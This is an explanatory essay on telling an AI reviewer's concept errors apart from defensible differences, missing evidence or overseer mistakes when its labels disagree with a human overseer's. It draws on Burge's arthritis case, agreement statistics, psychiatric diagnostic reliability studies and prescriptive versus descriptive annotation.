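# Telling an AI's concept errors from defensible differences in how a concept is drawn

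## Why the same disagreement can mean different things

Companies that run chatbots use AI systems to check text as well as to write it. An AI reviewer compares a reply with a written policy and attaches a label such as "harmful" or "medical advice". An overseer, meaning a person or body that can check and correct an AI's judgments, then looks over some of the labels and changes the ones that seem wrong. The overseer and the AI often disagree. Sometimes the AI has misapplied the label, and sometimes it has drawn the line where a sensible person might also have drawn it. The overseer has to tell these situations apart before deciding what to correct.

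Suppose a customer sends an online pharmacy's chatbot a photo of an ibuprofen packet and asks how many tablets to take. The chatbot repeats the dose on the packet, one or two tablets up to three times a day. The pharmacy has told its AI reviewer to flag medical advice. The reviewer flags this reply, but the overseer would have let it through.

A concept here is whatever a person or a system uses to treat different things as cases of one kind, and its boundary separates the cases it covers from those it does not. Both parties would presumably agree that telling a customer to double their blood-pressure tablets is medical advice and that giving the shop's opening hours is not. They disagree about cases near the boundary. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, notes that many people apply the same word slightly differently in non-central cases, and that we still credit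 many of them with the same concept. Sawyer also distinguishes having a concept from being able to define it. For example, someone might identify sofas without error and still have a wrong theory of what sofas are. An overseer should therefore give more weight to how the AI sorts replies than to the definition of "medical advice" it offers when asked.

### Five explanations for one flag

The reviewer and the overseer may have seen different evidence. If the reviewer read the whole conversation, in which the customer mentioned kidney disease, but the overseer read only the last reply, they have not yet disagreed about the same case.

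The flag may be a slip, a one-off wrong label that the reviewer would withdraw on a second look. In that case, the reviewer does not flag the same reply when the overseer presents it again.

The disagreement may be a concept error, meaning that the AI repeatedly misapplies the concept by the standard that governs its use in the task. For example, a pharmacy's rulebook (any written instructions the AI is to apply) might define medical advice as a recommendation fitted to a particular customer's condition, while the AI reviewer flags every reply that contains a drug's name and a number. The reviewer will then wrongly flag replies that only give the dose printed on the packet or the price of a box of sixteen tablets.

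Now suppose that the rulebook contains only the words "medical advice". The reviewer flags every reply that tells a person how much of a drug to take and passes everything else. This is a defensible alternative, meaning a different boundary that is applied consistently and that the governing standard does not rule out. That wording does not rule out the overseer's boundary either, so packet doses are an open question, meaning a kind of case that the governing rule does not settle.

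Finally, the overseer may be mistaken. A later page of the rulebook may count all dosage information as medical advice, and the overseer may have forgotten that page.

All of these look alike in the records, where each appears as one flag and one correction. But the remedies differ widely and include supplying the missing conversation, retraining the AI, writing a new rule and correcting the overseer. More than one explanation can also hold at once, as when an overseer who saw only half the conversation also misremembers the rule. How much room there is for a defensible alternative depends on whether the task is prescriptive, where every rater is meant to apply one rule, or descriptive, where each rater gives their own view.

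### Kappa and alpha

An overseer often first sees the disagreement as a number. The simplest is the share of cases on which the two labels match, but this is misleading when one label is rare. If the overseer counts 10 replies in 100 as medical advice, a reviewer that never flags anything still agrees with the overseer on 90. Two common measures, Jacob Cohen's kappa and Klaus Krippendorff's alpha, correct for the agreement expected by chance. On both, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. The reviewer that never flags anything has a kappa of 0.

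Here are invented counts for a reviewer that does flag things:

| | Overseer: medical advice | Overseer: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: medical advice | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| AI: not | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The labels match on 8 + 78 = 86 replies, so the observed agreement is 0.86. To find the chance level, take the rate at which each side flags replies and suppose that the two flag independently. Both would then flag a reply with probability 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, and both would pass it with probability 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, which makes 0.74 together. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

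kappa = (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.12 / 0.26 ≈ 0.46

Alpha starts from disagreement. The observed disagreement is 0.14. For the chance level, alpha pools all 200 labels, 30 of them flags and 170 not, and asks how often two labels drawn at random from the pool would differ: 2 × 30 × 170 / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.256. Then

alpha = 1 − 0.14 / 0.256 ≈ 0.45

With two raters and a yes-or-no label, the two measures usually give similar values. Alpha takes more work, but it can handle any number of raters and missing labels, and on a graded scale it can give less weight to small differences between ratings than to large ones.

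Neither calculation accounts for why the labels differ. The twelve replies that only the AI flagged might be twelve packet doses or twelve unrelated slips, and kappa is 0.46 in both cases. A reviewer with a concept error can therefore have the same score as one with a defensible alternative. The pharmacy must read the twelve replies to learn which kind of reviewer it has.

### The patient with arthritis in his thigh

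Slips and missing evidence are comparatively easy to find once someone looks. A concept error and a defensible alternative are harder to tell apart, because both produce labels that consistently differ from the overseer's. Philosophers have argued for decades about a speaker in much the same position.

In *Individualism and the mental*, Tyler Burge (1979) imagines a competent English speaker who has had arthritis for years. He knows that stiffening joints are a symptom, that his wrists and fingers hurt more than his ankles, and that liver cancer would be worse. He also believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, and tells his doctor so. The doctor replies that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, drops the belief, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

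Burge then changes only how the patient's community uses the word "arthritis". People there apply it to a wider range of rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. The patient has the same body and the same sensations, and he has heard and spoken the same words, up to the moment when he voices his fear. By his community's usage, he has made no mistake.

In the last step, Burge interprets that second situation as one where the patient has no beliefs about arthritis at all, because the word means something else in his community (Burge later calls it "tharthritis"). The two patients are alike on the inside, yet one has a false belief about arthritis and the other a true belief about tharthritis, because the people around them use the word differently. This view is called social externalism.

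Burge holds that the first patient has our concept of arthritis and misapplies it, rather than having a private concept and a true belief. He starts from how people ordinarily describe one another. We would readily say that the man thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, just as we would report his many correct beliefs about the disease. People can normally have a concept they only partly understand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* makes the general point that a person can have thoughts about electrons without being infallible about their nature. The patient's own conduct also fits this reading, since he treats the doctor's reply as news about the thing he was already worried about.

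Some speakers do mean something else by a word. In *Incomplete Understanding Without Analyticity*, Sakai (2022) discusses another of Burge's examples, a man who says he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast. The reasonable interpretation is that "orangutans" means orange juice, and on that reading what he says is true. His use of the word is so far from the ordinary one that giving it the standard meaning would attribute an absurd belief to him. Burge was less sure than most philosophers that we must reinterpret the man's words.

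A speaker can also depart from the shared meaning on purpose. In *Individualism and Interpretation*, Jackman describes someone who insists on calling stools "chairs", knows that other people do not, and warns those who might be confused. Jackman argues that it would be perverse to say this person has a false belief about chairs. Persisting in a use despite correction is weaker evidence that the speaker means something different. Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, discusses young children who keep misusing a word however often adults correct them. Sometimes the child has attached another concept to the word, and sometimes we find it more natural to say that the child is misusing our concept.

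Having a different concept does not by itself make an AI reviewer's labels defensible. The pharmacy asked the reviewer to apply the pharmacy's concept of medical advice. If the rulebook defines that concept, a reviewer that applies its own instead, however consistently, produces wrong labels, just as the stool-caller would if a furniture shop hired him to count its chairs. The reviewer's concept is a defensible alternative only where the rulebook leaves room for it.

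### The objection that he means something else

Several philosophers reject Burge's description of the first patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind*, Crane argued in 1991 that the patient's dispositions are exactly the same in both communities, so there is no reason to give him different concepts. On Crane's view, the patient has the concept of tharthritis in both communities and is right about his thigh in both. Jackman reports that Donald Davidson also thought the patient and the doctor mean different things by "arthritis", and that when the patient accepts the doctor's correction, he changes what he means so as to be understood more easily. If this is correct, a great many apparent concept errors are true statements in a slightly different language.

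Jackman replies that what the patient means depends on the setting. The patient has gone to a doctor about a disease to draw on the doctor's expertise, so he plausibly intends the word as doctors use it. His reaction supports this, because when his beliefs about "arthritis" turn out to conflict, he keeps the ones that agree with medical usage. Jackman concedes that the same man may well mean tharthritis when he grumbles to his brother about the cold weather. *Incorrect understanding and concept possession* adds that the patient takes his own understanding to be partial, so no rival concept matches it. A person who thinks "arthritis is whatever this disease is, and I know some of it" lacks the settled private definition that the objection requires.

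The reply works for the consulting room, and an AI reviewer with a rulebook is in a similar position, because its task is to apply someone else's term. A reviewer asked for its own opinion, with no rulebook, is closer to the man talking to his brother. Willingness to accept correction is still an imperfect clue in both settings. Cappelen and Deutsch argue in *Reference Without Deference* that Burge's case never depended on deference to experts, although it is usually retold that way, and that people share meanings without such deference. A language model may also give in to any objection, sound or unsound, so an overseer needs tests of self-consistency as well.

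Åsa Maria Wikforss raises a different objection, which bears on the overseer's fallibility. She suggests that the patient's mistake may not be about the concept. Medical discoveries might one day lead experts to conclude that arthritis can afflict the ligaments, in which case the patient and the doctor would have had different theories of one disease. Sawyer answers that Burge may stipulate that the word correctly applies only to ailments of the joints, and that the objection confuses the position of someone inside the story with that of the person telling it. This seems right as a defence of Burge, but an overseer is inside the story. Nobody has stipulated that the overseer's boundary is correct, so the only protection is to check it against the rulebook in the same way as the AI's.

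### What a wrong verdict costs

A correction usually affects more than the reply that prompted it. Developers can put corrected labels back into training or add them to the AI's instructions as examples, and either way the AI may apply the same correction to replies no one has reviewed.

When the AI's reading is defensible but the overseer marks it wrong, training turns one person's habit into the AI's policy, even though another overseer might have sided with the AI. Anyone who reads the records later will assume that the pharmacy had decided about packet doses when it had not. Fifty corrections on packet doses could also teach the AI to pass doses in general, including ones the chatbot worked out itself, which nobody intended.

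The opposite mistake is to accept a concept error as a defensible way to draw the concept. A human reviewer with an odd idea of medical advice works alongside colleagues who do not share it, but a single AI reviewer may read every reply the pharmacy sends, and it will repeat the error wherever the same pattern appears. If the pharmacy then uses those labels to train its next chatbot, the chatbot may learn to withhold the dose printed on the packet from people who ask for it.

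Confusing the other explanations also does harm. An overseer who mistakes a slip for a concept error may rewrite a rule that was working. One who "corrects" a flag that was based on the customer's kidney disease trains the AI to ignore the most important sentence in the conversation. An overseer who enforces a misremembered rule trains the AI to depart from the rulebook, and kappa rises because the AI now agrees with the mistaken overseer.

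### An earlier argument about concepts and values

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that research on making AI systems share human values has skipped a stage. They begin with a person standing in the bike lane, waiting to cross a busy street. The person probably hasn't noticed the lane or doesn't know what it is, but an observer who assumes that everyone has the bike lane in mind might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle. Without knowing how the person divides up the street, the observer misreads what the person wants.

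Their formal version concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from their actions. The standard method estimates P(R | ζ), the probability that the person has goals R given their path ζ, and assumes that they planned the path with a correct picture of their surroundings. Rane and colleagues instead estimate the goals and the person's picture of their surroundings, T̃, jointly, as P(R, T̃ | ζ). They tested both methods on simulated walkers in small grid mazes. In one case, a walker did not realise that certain squares were passable, and so reached its preferred goal in only one maze out of three. The standard method inferred with confidence that the walker preferred the other goal, while the joint method inferred the correct preference. The judgments of 100 people who watched the same routes also took the walker's picture of the maze into account,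 and were closer to the joint method's results than to the standard method's.

A follow-up paper, *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), made the case more broadly, with examples from the image classifiers and self-driving cars of the time. One system had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. This is clearly a concept error by the standard of the task, but nobody would have noticed it on pictures of wolves in snow.

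The 2023 experiments support a narrower claim than the paper's title. The successful method inferred concepts and goals together, so it gives little reason to think that concepts must come first. The simulations do show how an observer who misjudges someone's concepts can be confidently wrong about their goals. An overseer runs the same risk when deciding that a reviewer which flags packet doses is "too cautious". That is a judgement about the reviewer's aims, but the flags may come from where it draws the line, or simply from a missing fact. Rane and colleagues illustrate their maze with a woman who has the same concept of a building as everyone else, but walks past her favourite bakery's courtyard because she does not know that the building in front of it is unlocked.

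## Checking that both sides judged the same case on the same evidence

An overseer should first rule out missing evidence, such as the customer's kidney disease, because every later check assumes that both sides judged the same case. Psychiatrists have worked on the same problem for decades. They rarely have a blood test or scan that settles a diagnosis, and two psychiatrists often diagnose the same patient differently.

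### Where diagnostic disagreements come from

The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and his colleagues sorted the causes of diagnostic disagreement into five kinds of "variance". *Diagnostic Stability of Psychiatric Disorders in Re-Admitted Psychiatric Patients in Kerman, Iran* (Alavi, Nakhaee and Sabahi, 2014) lists them as subject, occasion, information, observation and criterion variance. Observation variance there includes doctors interpreting the same symptom differently. Some later lists make interpretation a separate source, including the one in *Use of a structured functional evaluation process for independent medical evaluations* (Bachmann, de Boer and colleagues, 2016), a plan for a study of how psychiatrists judge whether someone can work.

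| Source of variance | Two doctors | An AI reviewer and an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient changed between examinations, or told each doctor something different | Someone edited the chatbot's reply after the AI had reviewed it |
| Occasion | The doctors saw different episodes of one illness | The AI reviewed a customer's conversation on Monday, and the overseer read the same customer's conversation on Thursday |
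| Information | The doctors asked different questions and so learned different things | The AI received only the last turn of the conversation, and the overseer read all of it |
| Observation | Both heard the same answer, but only one noticed or remembered it | Both had the whole conversation, but one overlooked the mention of kidney disease |
| Interpretation | Both noticed a symptom but gave it different weight | Both noticed a remark about "a bit of kidney trouble", but only one thought it mattered |
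| Criterion | The doctors applied different criteria to the same findings | One counts packet doses as medical advice, and the other does not |

Only criterion variance is directly about where the concept's boundary lies. Interpretation variance is partly about this too, because deciding that a remark matters to whether a reply is medical advice is partly deciding what medical advice is. The other four can make two parties disagree even when they have exactly the same concept.

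They can also look like a difference between concepts. Suppose the pharmacy's software passes text to the AI reviewer but drops images. The reviewer sees a question about how many tablets to take and a reply that gives a number. Unless the reply mentions the packet, the reviewer can't tell that the number came from there. Its flag would seem to reflect a strict view of packet doses, although the reviewer didn't know it was judging one.

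Old records are a poor guide to why two labels differ. Alavi and colleagues followed 485 patients readmitted to a psychiatric hospital in Kerman. Of those first diagnosed there with bipolar disorder, 71% had the same diagnosis at their last admission, compared with 28.5% for schizoaffective disorder. They note that a changed diagnosis may mean that the illness developed, that the doctors learned something new, or that the diagnosis was unreliable. An overseer who compares the AI's labels from March with a colleague's from June has the same difficulty, because the case or the evidence may have changed in between.

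### Asking the two doctors why they differed

*The Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited* (Aboraya, Rankin and colleagues, 2006) describes a 1962 study in which Ward and colleagues tried to find out which causes of diagnostic disagreement mattered most. An experienced psychiatrist interviewed a patient, and a second psychiatrist interviewed the same patient a few minutes later. The two then discussed their diagnoses and worked out why they differed. They attributed 5% of the disagreements to the patient's inconsistency, 32.5% to the clinician's, and 62.5% to the nomenclature, the profession's official list of diagnoses and their descriptions.

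This is plausible because the descriptions of the time were brief and general. *Clinical criteria for psychiatric diagnosis and DSM-III* (Spitzer, Endicott and Robins, 1975) similarly identified differences between the formal criteria psychiatrists used as the largest source of unreliability. But in Ward's study, the people who disagreed were also the ones who explained why, and it is more comfortable to blame the manual than to admit missing a symptom. The short break also left the patient little time to change.

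Studies with other designs have found very different shares for each cause of disagreement. In *Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women* (2024), differences in what the participants reported explained 73.2% of mismatched diagnoses under one diagnostic manual and 92.2% under another. The doctors used a structured interview, which presumably left less room for differing criteria, so more of the remaining disagreement came from the participants' answers. Even though most of Ward's disputes were about the rulebook, an overseer therefore cannot assume that most disputes with an AI are too. Ward's study is useful because the two parties met and traced their disagreement to a cause instead of only counting it.

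Comparing labels alone can miss much of the agreement between two judges. In a companion study from the same research group, *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Beck, Ward and colleagues, 1962), pairs of psychiatrists independently examined 153 patients and agreed on the specific diagnosis for 54% of them. When both were certain, they agreed in 81% of cases. When each could also name an alternative, one of the first doctor's diagnoses matched one of the second's in 82% of cases. Some of the rise from 54% to 82% is automatic, because two guesses each give more chances of a match, but 54% probably understates how close the doctors' judgments were.

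### The same patients in New York and London

The best-known attempt to separate concepts from evidence in psychiatry began with a puzzling difference between American and British hospital statistics. After adjustment for age, first admissions for schizophrenia were about 50% higher in the United States than in England and Wales. For manic-depressive psychosis, the rate in England and Wales was nine times the American rate (Little, 1969, *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry*).

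A real difference of that size would have been an important clue to the causes of both illnesses. But the difference might also have come from social conditions that affected who went to hospital, or from doctors in the two countries using the same names for different things. Little recalls a precedent from general medicine, in which American hospitals reported a puzzling amount of chronic emphysema and British hospitals an excess of chronic bronchitis, until doctors from both countries worked together and found that they were using different names for the same condition.

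The US-UK Diagnostic Project, with psychiatrists in New York and London, set out to explain the gap. It first had the same team diagnose patients in both countries. *Cross-National Study of Diagnosis of the Mental Disorders* (Cooper, Kendell and colleagues, 1969) compared consecutive admissions to an American state hospital and an English area mental hospital. The project's psychiatrists diagnosed these patients independently of the hospital staff, using a semi-structured interview, which sets the main questions but lets the interviewer follow up an answer. Little, who used a schedule developed in connection with the project, reports that trained observers' ratings in the main part of the interview correlated at 0.84 on average.

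The project's diagnoses for the two hospitals were more alike than the hospitals' own diagnoses, so much of the gap had come from the staff. Some of the gap remained, however, and Cooper and colleagues concluded that the two groups of patients also differed. Terminology therefore did not explain the whole gap.

In a second paper under the same title, Gurland, Fleiss and colleagues (1969) found that patients with similar symptoms mostly received similar diagnoses in New York and London. The exception was a group with marked disturbance of mood and little disorganisation. The New York staff tended to diagnose these patients with schizophrenia, and the London staff with affective illness, a disorder of mood such as depression or mania.

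The diagnoses might still have differed for some reason other than the concepts. The hospital doctors had conducted their own interviews, so the New York staff might have asked different questions and heard different answers. To exclude that, the project filmed diagnostic interviews with eight patients, three American and five English. It then showed the tapes to two large audiences of psychiatrists, one from the eastern United States and the other from around the British Isles, so both groups judged each patient on the same interview.

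The two audiences still disagreed widely about some of the patients. In one of the most disputed cases, 69% of the American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia, compared with 2% of the British. Across the tapes, the American concept of schizophrenia was much broader and included part of what British psychiatrists regarded as depressive illness, and substantial parts of manic illness, neurotic illness and personality disorder.

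The tapes removed subject, occasion and information variance, so the disagreement had to come from what the psychiatrists noticed, how they weighed it or which criteria they applied. One country's psychiatrists kept giving the same diagnosis to patients whom the other country's psychiatrists placed in several other categories. We would expect this pattern if the first group drew a wider boundary, whereas simple inattention would have produced mistakes in all directions. In a later overview of the project, Gurland concludes that differing criteria accounted for the gap in admission rates.

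Kendell, Pichot and von Cranach (1974), in *Diagnostic criteria of English, French, and German psychiatrists*, repeated the exercise with 27 patients from a London hospital and audiences in London, Paris and Munich. This time the audiences had similar concepts of schizophrenia, but the English had much broader concepts of affective illness than the French, with the Germans in between. Two groups can therefore share one concept and differ on a related one, so an overseer should run the check separately for each label.

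The tapes cannot fully separate a difference in criteria from a difference in what people have learned to see, which matters for AI review. Little describes a 1968 study by Hordern and colleagues in which American and British psychiatrists ranked the signs needed for a diagnosis of schizophrenia in a similar order, yet diagnosed it in different people. Little attributes this to each group having learned to pick out some signs and overlook others. Kendell and colleagues also found that psychiatrists in the three cities used terms such as "agitation" and "thought disorder" differently. Two doctors may agree that schizophrenia requires thought disorder and still disagree about a diagnosis, because one sees thought disorder where the other sees a patient who is rambling.

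The tapes also did not show which country was right. That would have required a standard both accepted, and psychiatrists soon tried to supply one.

### What written criteria achieved

In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-III, the third edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, with explicit criteria for many disorders. The World Health Organization's ICD-10 brought in a similar approach in the early 1990s. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, collect kappa values from before and after the change:

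| Diagnosis | Six studies, 1956–72 | Helzer and colleagues, 1977 | DSM-III field trials, 1980 | DSM-5 field trials, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mania or bipolar I disorder | 0.41 (all mood disorders) | 0.82 | 0.83 (all mood disorders) | 0.56 |
| Depression | included above | 0.55 | included above | 0.28 |
| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

The DSM-III trials seemed to have solved the problem, and for years few people checked. The figures from the DSM-5 trials are closer to those from before 1980 than to those from the DSM-III trials, and for anxiety they are lower than before 1980. The columns are not strictly comparable, because the trials differed in design and in how finely they divided the disorders. The DSM-5 trials also measured test-retest reliability, in which a second clinician sees the patient on another occasion, so some of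 the disagreement may have come from changes in the patients' answers. But Helzer and colleagues also used a test-retest design, and their figures were much higher.

Meanwhile, the standard for a good result had fallen. In the 1970s, Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory, while the DSM-5 trials described 0.40 to 0.59 as "good". An overseer who reads that an AI and its reviewers reached "good agreement" therefore needs the number to know how closely they agreed.

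### Nine written cases and 1,038 doctors

Boberg and colleagues then ran their own large test, in which everyone who judged a given case saw the same evidence. They recruited 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries of Europe and South America. Each doctor received two of nine written cases at random and chose one diagnosis per case from a list of 30. Some finished only one case, so the test produced 1,902 diagnoses.

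Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time, against 13% expected by chance, which gives a Krippendorff's alpha of (0.55 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13), or about 0.48. The researchers call this poor, following Krippendorff's guidance, though it would count as good on the DSM-5 trials' scale. Psychiatrists did not do statistically significantly better than trainees, and years of experience made no significant difference either.

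The researchers had also chosen a reference diagnosis for each case, and 66% of the answers matched it. The match rate was 94% for bipolar disorder and 92% for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), but only 37%, 43% and 54% for the three schizophrenia cases. The other answers on those three cases followed a pattern. Most of the doctors who departed from the reference chose OCD on the first case and a personality disorder on the second, and the most common alternative on the third was bipolar disorder.

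Both manuals had by then contained detailed criteria for decades, but the doctors still disagreed, partly because nobody told them to apply the criteria. The cases contained enough information for an ICD-10 diagnosis, but the doctors could answer from habit and general impression, as many probably do at work. Aboraya and colleagues had already found in 2006 that reliability had improved in research, where psychiatrists used structured interviews and applied criteria strictly, but remained poor among practising clinicians.

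ICD-10 also ranks disorders, and when a patient has symptoms of several, the highest-ranking one takes precedence. Boberg and colleagues think that many doctors fixed on a conspicuous symptom, such as an obsession, and gave too little weight to psychotic symptoms that should have decided the diagnosis. This is a reasonable inference from the pattern of answers, but the survey asked for a diagnosis, which alone cannot show why a doctor chose OCD. The doctor might have missed the psychotic symptoms (observation variance), noticed them but thought them minor (interpretation variance), or forgotten the ranking (criterion variance). Each would call for different training.

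Aboraya and colleagues add that some criteria remain vague and that most patients do not fit the classic descriptions. Better wording would reduce the vagueness, but cases would still fall between the categories.

Boberg and colleagues describe the answers that differed from the reference as "inaccurate". In the first schizophrenia case, however, 41% chose OCD and 37% schizophrenia, and in the second, 45% chose a personality disorder and 43% schizophrenia. If the most common answer had been used as the reference, schizophrenia would have been marked wrong in both cases.

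However, the researchers asked for an ICD-10 diagnosis, so the answers should be judged by ICD-10's rules, not by how many doctors gave them. If a case contains the symptoms of schizophrenia and the ranking puts schizophrenia above OCD, then choosing OCD misapplies the manual. The doctors clearly recognized OCD in a typical case. Only 54% gave the reference diagnosis even for a schizophrenia case from a published ICD-10 casebook, so the way the researchers wrote their own cases cannot fully explain the result.

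Three of the authors wrote the remaining seven cases and decided on the answers with senior colleagues. They call these answers points of comparison, not "a definitive ground truth". The word "inaccurate" is fair if it means "contrary to ICD-10, as a panel of specialists applied it to this text", but it is too strong as a claim about what is really wrong with such a patient or whether a doctor reasoned badly. No doctor judged the same case twice, so the study also can't show whether any one doctor's mistake was a slip or a concept error.

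### Running the check

For a disputed label, the overseer should first put together a single file. At the pharmacy, this would contain the full conversation with its images, the chatbot's reply exactly as the customer received it, and the rulebook in force that day. The overseer should then compare the file with what the software actually sent to the AI and with what the overseer saw on screen. If a photo is missing in one case, photos are probably missing in others. If privacy rules keep part of a conversation from the overseer, both sides can work from the shorter version, but the overseer should not use the result to correct a label the AI gave on the longer one.

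Both sides judge the file afresh, and neither should know the other's label, because it could influence their judgment. In a 1968 experiment that Little describes, Temerlin told psychiatrists that two qualified psychiatrists thought a man was psychotic, then played them a recorded interview with him. The man was mentally healthy, but 15 of the 25 psychiatrists diagnosed psychosis, and the other ten diagnosed something milder. No one diagnosed psychosis in a control group that had not heard the suggestion. A language model that learns its overseer's view in advance may be just as easily influenced.

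Before giving a label, each side writes down the relevant details it noticed in the file, if possible in the conversation's own words. "The customer says she has kidney disease" is an observation, while "the reply gives personalised advice" already contains much of the verdict. Temerlin had also asked participants for descriptions, but most mixed in their conclusions or gave only conclusions. Little also retells a story from the psychiatrist Heinz Lehmann about a trainee who diagnosed schizophrenia after recording signs that included withdrawal and "ambivalence". Lehmann interviewed the patient and found someone tense and reserved who could not decide whether to stay in hospital or go home. If the trainee had written that down, a colleague could have questioned the diagnosis without seeing the patient.

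The two sides then exchange their lists, still without their labels. If one side missed a fact that the other listed, it looks at the case again and relabels the reply with that fact in mind. If the labels then match, the overseer records the cause of the disagreement as missed evidence and does not change the rulebook. An AI's list may not reflect what produced its label, but the overseer can test an item by deleting it from a copy of the file and asking for a new label. If the reviewer still flags the reply when the conversation no longer mentions kidney disease, its flag did not depend on the disease.

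Both sides can have the same evidence and still not have enough to decide the case. Bachmann and colleagues expected videotaped interviews to remove differences in what claimants told each psychiatrist, but warned that they could increase differences of interpretation if the interviewer had not asked something the viewers needed to know. A conversation log has the same weakness, since neither the AI nor the overseer can ask the customer for more information. Both should be free to answer that the file does not contain enough to decide. Otherwise each will fill the gap with a guess, and any difference between the guesses will look like a dispute about the concept.

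The overseer should compare the labels only after this. Suppose both sides now have the photo of the ibuprofen packet, and both have written that the reply repeats the printed dose and that the customer mentioned no illness. If the AI reviewer still flags the reply and the overseer still passes it, a missing fact probably doesn't explain the disagreement, and the overseer can then ask what each means by "medical advice".

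## Deciding whether the task has one right answer

Even after both sides have judged the ibuprofen reply on the same evidence, the overseer needs a standard before calling either label wrong, and that standard depends on why someone asked for the label. The pharmacy wants the reviewer to apply its policy, so a label that goes against the policy is a mistake. A researcher studying what people regard as medical advice would record the same label as a finding.

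### Applying a rule or reporting a view

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named these two kinds of task "prescriptive" and "descriptive" in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Their paper is about annotation, which means labelling examples that developers use to train or test an AI system. In a prescriptive task, annotators set aside their own opinions and apply one view, which the rule-giver has written into guidelines. In a descriptive task, they report their own views, and the finished dataset works like a very detailed opinion survey. A social media company that needs a model to enforce its content policy should set a prescriptive task, and a researcher studying how beliefs about hate speech differ should set a descriptive one.

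Suppose ten people label the chatbot's reply about the packet dose. Nine say it isn't medical advice, and one, a retired nurse, says it is. If the pharmacy hired all ten to apply a rulebook that defines medical advice as a recommendation fitted to a particular customer's condition, the nurse has made an error, and the pharmacy should correct her label. But if the pharmacy was asking ten customers what they would call medical advice, her answer is as valid as the others, and changing it would falsify the survey. In both cases, whether she made an error doesn't depend on how many people disagreed with her, just as the most common diagnosis did not determine what ICD-10 required.

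Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in a prescriptive task as a call to action, because either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. In a descriptive task, disagreement may reflect a real difference in belief or a mistake, and there is no answer key to check against. A low kappa is therefore a warning in a prescriptive task, but in a descriptive task it shows at most how subjective the task is.

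To illustrate the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The last group made the same decision with only a short definition.

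| What the annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition did not improve agreement. The group given it also disagreed about much the same posts as the group reporting its feelings, which suggests that people with little guidance fall back on their own views even when the question mentions criteria. A pharmacy whose rulebook contains only the words "medical advice" has probably not set a prescriptive task in practice, even if it firmly intended a single answer.

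The second group's high figure shows that detailed guidelines can get people to apply the same view, but it isn't evidence that the view is good. Röttger and colleagues do see an advantage in writing the view down, since outsiders can then read what the labels encode and object to it.

The intended use of the labels is a better guide to whether a task has one right answer than the amount of disagreement is. If the pharmacy will block replies because of the labels, it needs one policy and someone responsible for it. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, describe a circular argument in which people take differing labels as a sign that a task is subjective, then use its subjectivity to explain why the labels differ. Annotators also disagree on tasks that sound factual. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues,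 2024) gives the example of whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird".

### Two questions about one rule

Even when a task is clearly prescriptive, the wording of the question can change the answer. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple rules for clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Some participants only reported which features were present, and the researchers counted a violation whenever a participant reported at least one. Others read the rule and judged whether the item broke it. In each version, 20 participants assessed each of the 2,000 items per rule.

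The two methods ought to have given the same result, but people found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly than when they reported features. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Telling the people who reported features what the features were for did not remove the gap. Models trained on the feature reports also wrongly predicted more violations.

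Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone, but they leave open which method is correct. The pharmacy's software might ask the AI "Does this reply recommend a dose?" and treat every yes as a violation, while the overseer asks whether the reply breaks the rule. The AI and the overseer may then disagree about many replies even if they agree on what medical advice is. The pharmacy has to choose one of these questions and put it to both.

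### Variation in place of disagreement

For most of the history of machine learning, developers treated every labelling task as though it had one right answer. They collected several labels for each example, kept the most common and discarded the rest as noise. Perspectivism is the view that some of the differences between labels have valid reasons and belong in the data.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, supplied the usual term for such differences. Human label variation is "plausible variation in annotation", and it can arise because an example is ambiguous, because the annotator is uncertain, because people really do disagree, or because several answers are correct. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" for the whole group because it implies that the views cannot all hold. One of her examples is an indirect answer. Someone who is asked whether everything is OK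 replies that they are just mad at their agent, and an annotator must decide whether that means yes or no. Either label is reasonable, and the people who chose them need not be in dispute. (One annotator might even accept both, which a form with a single box would hide.)

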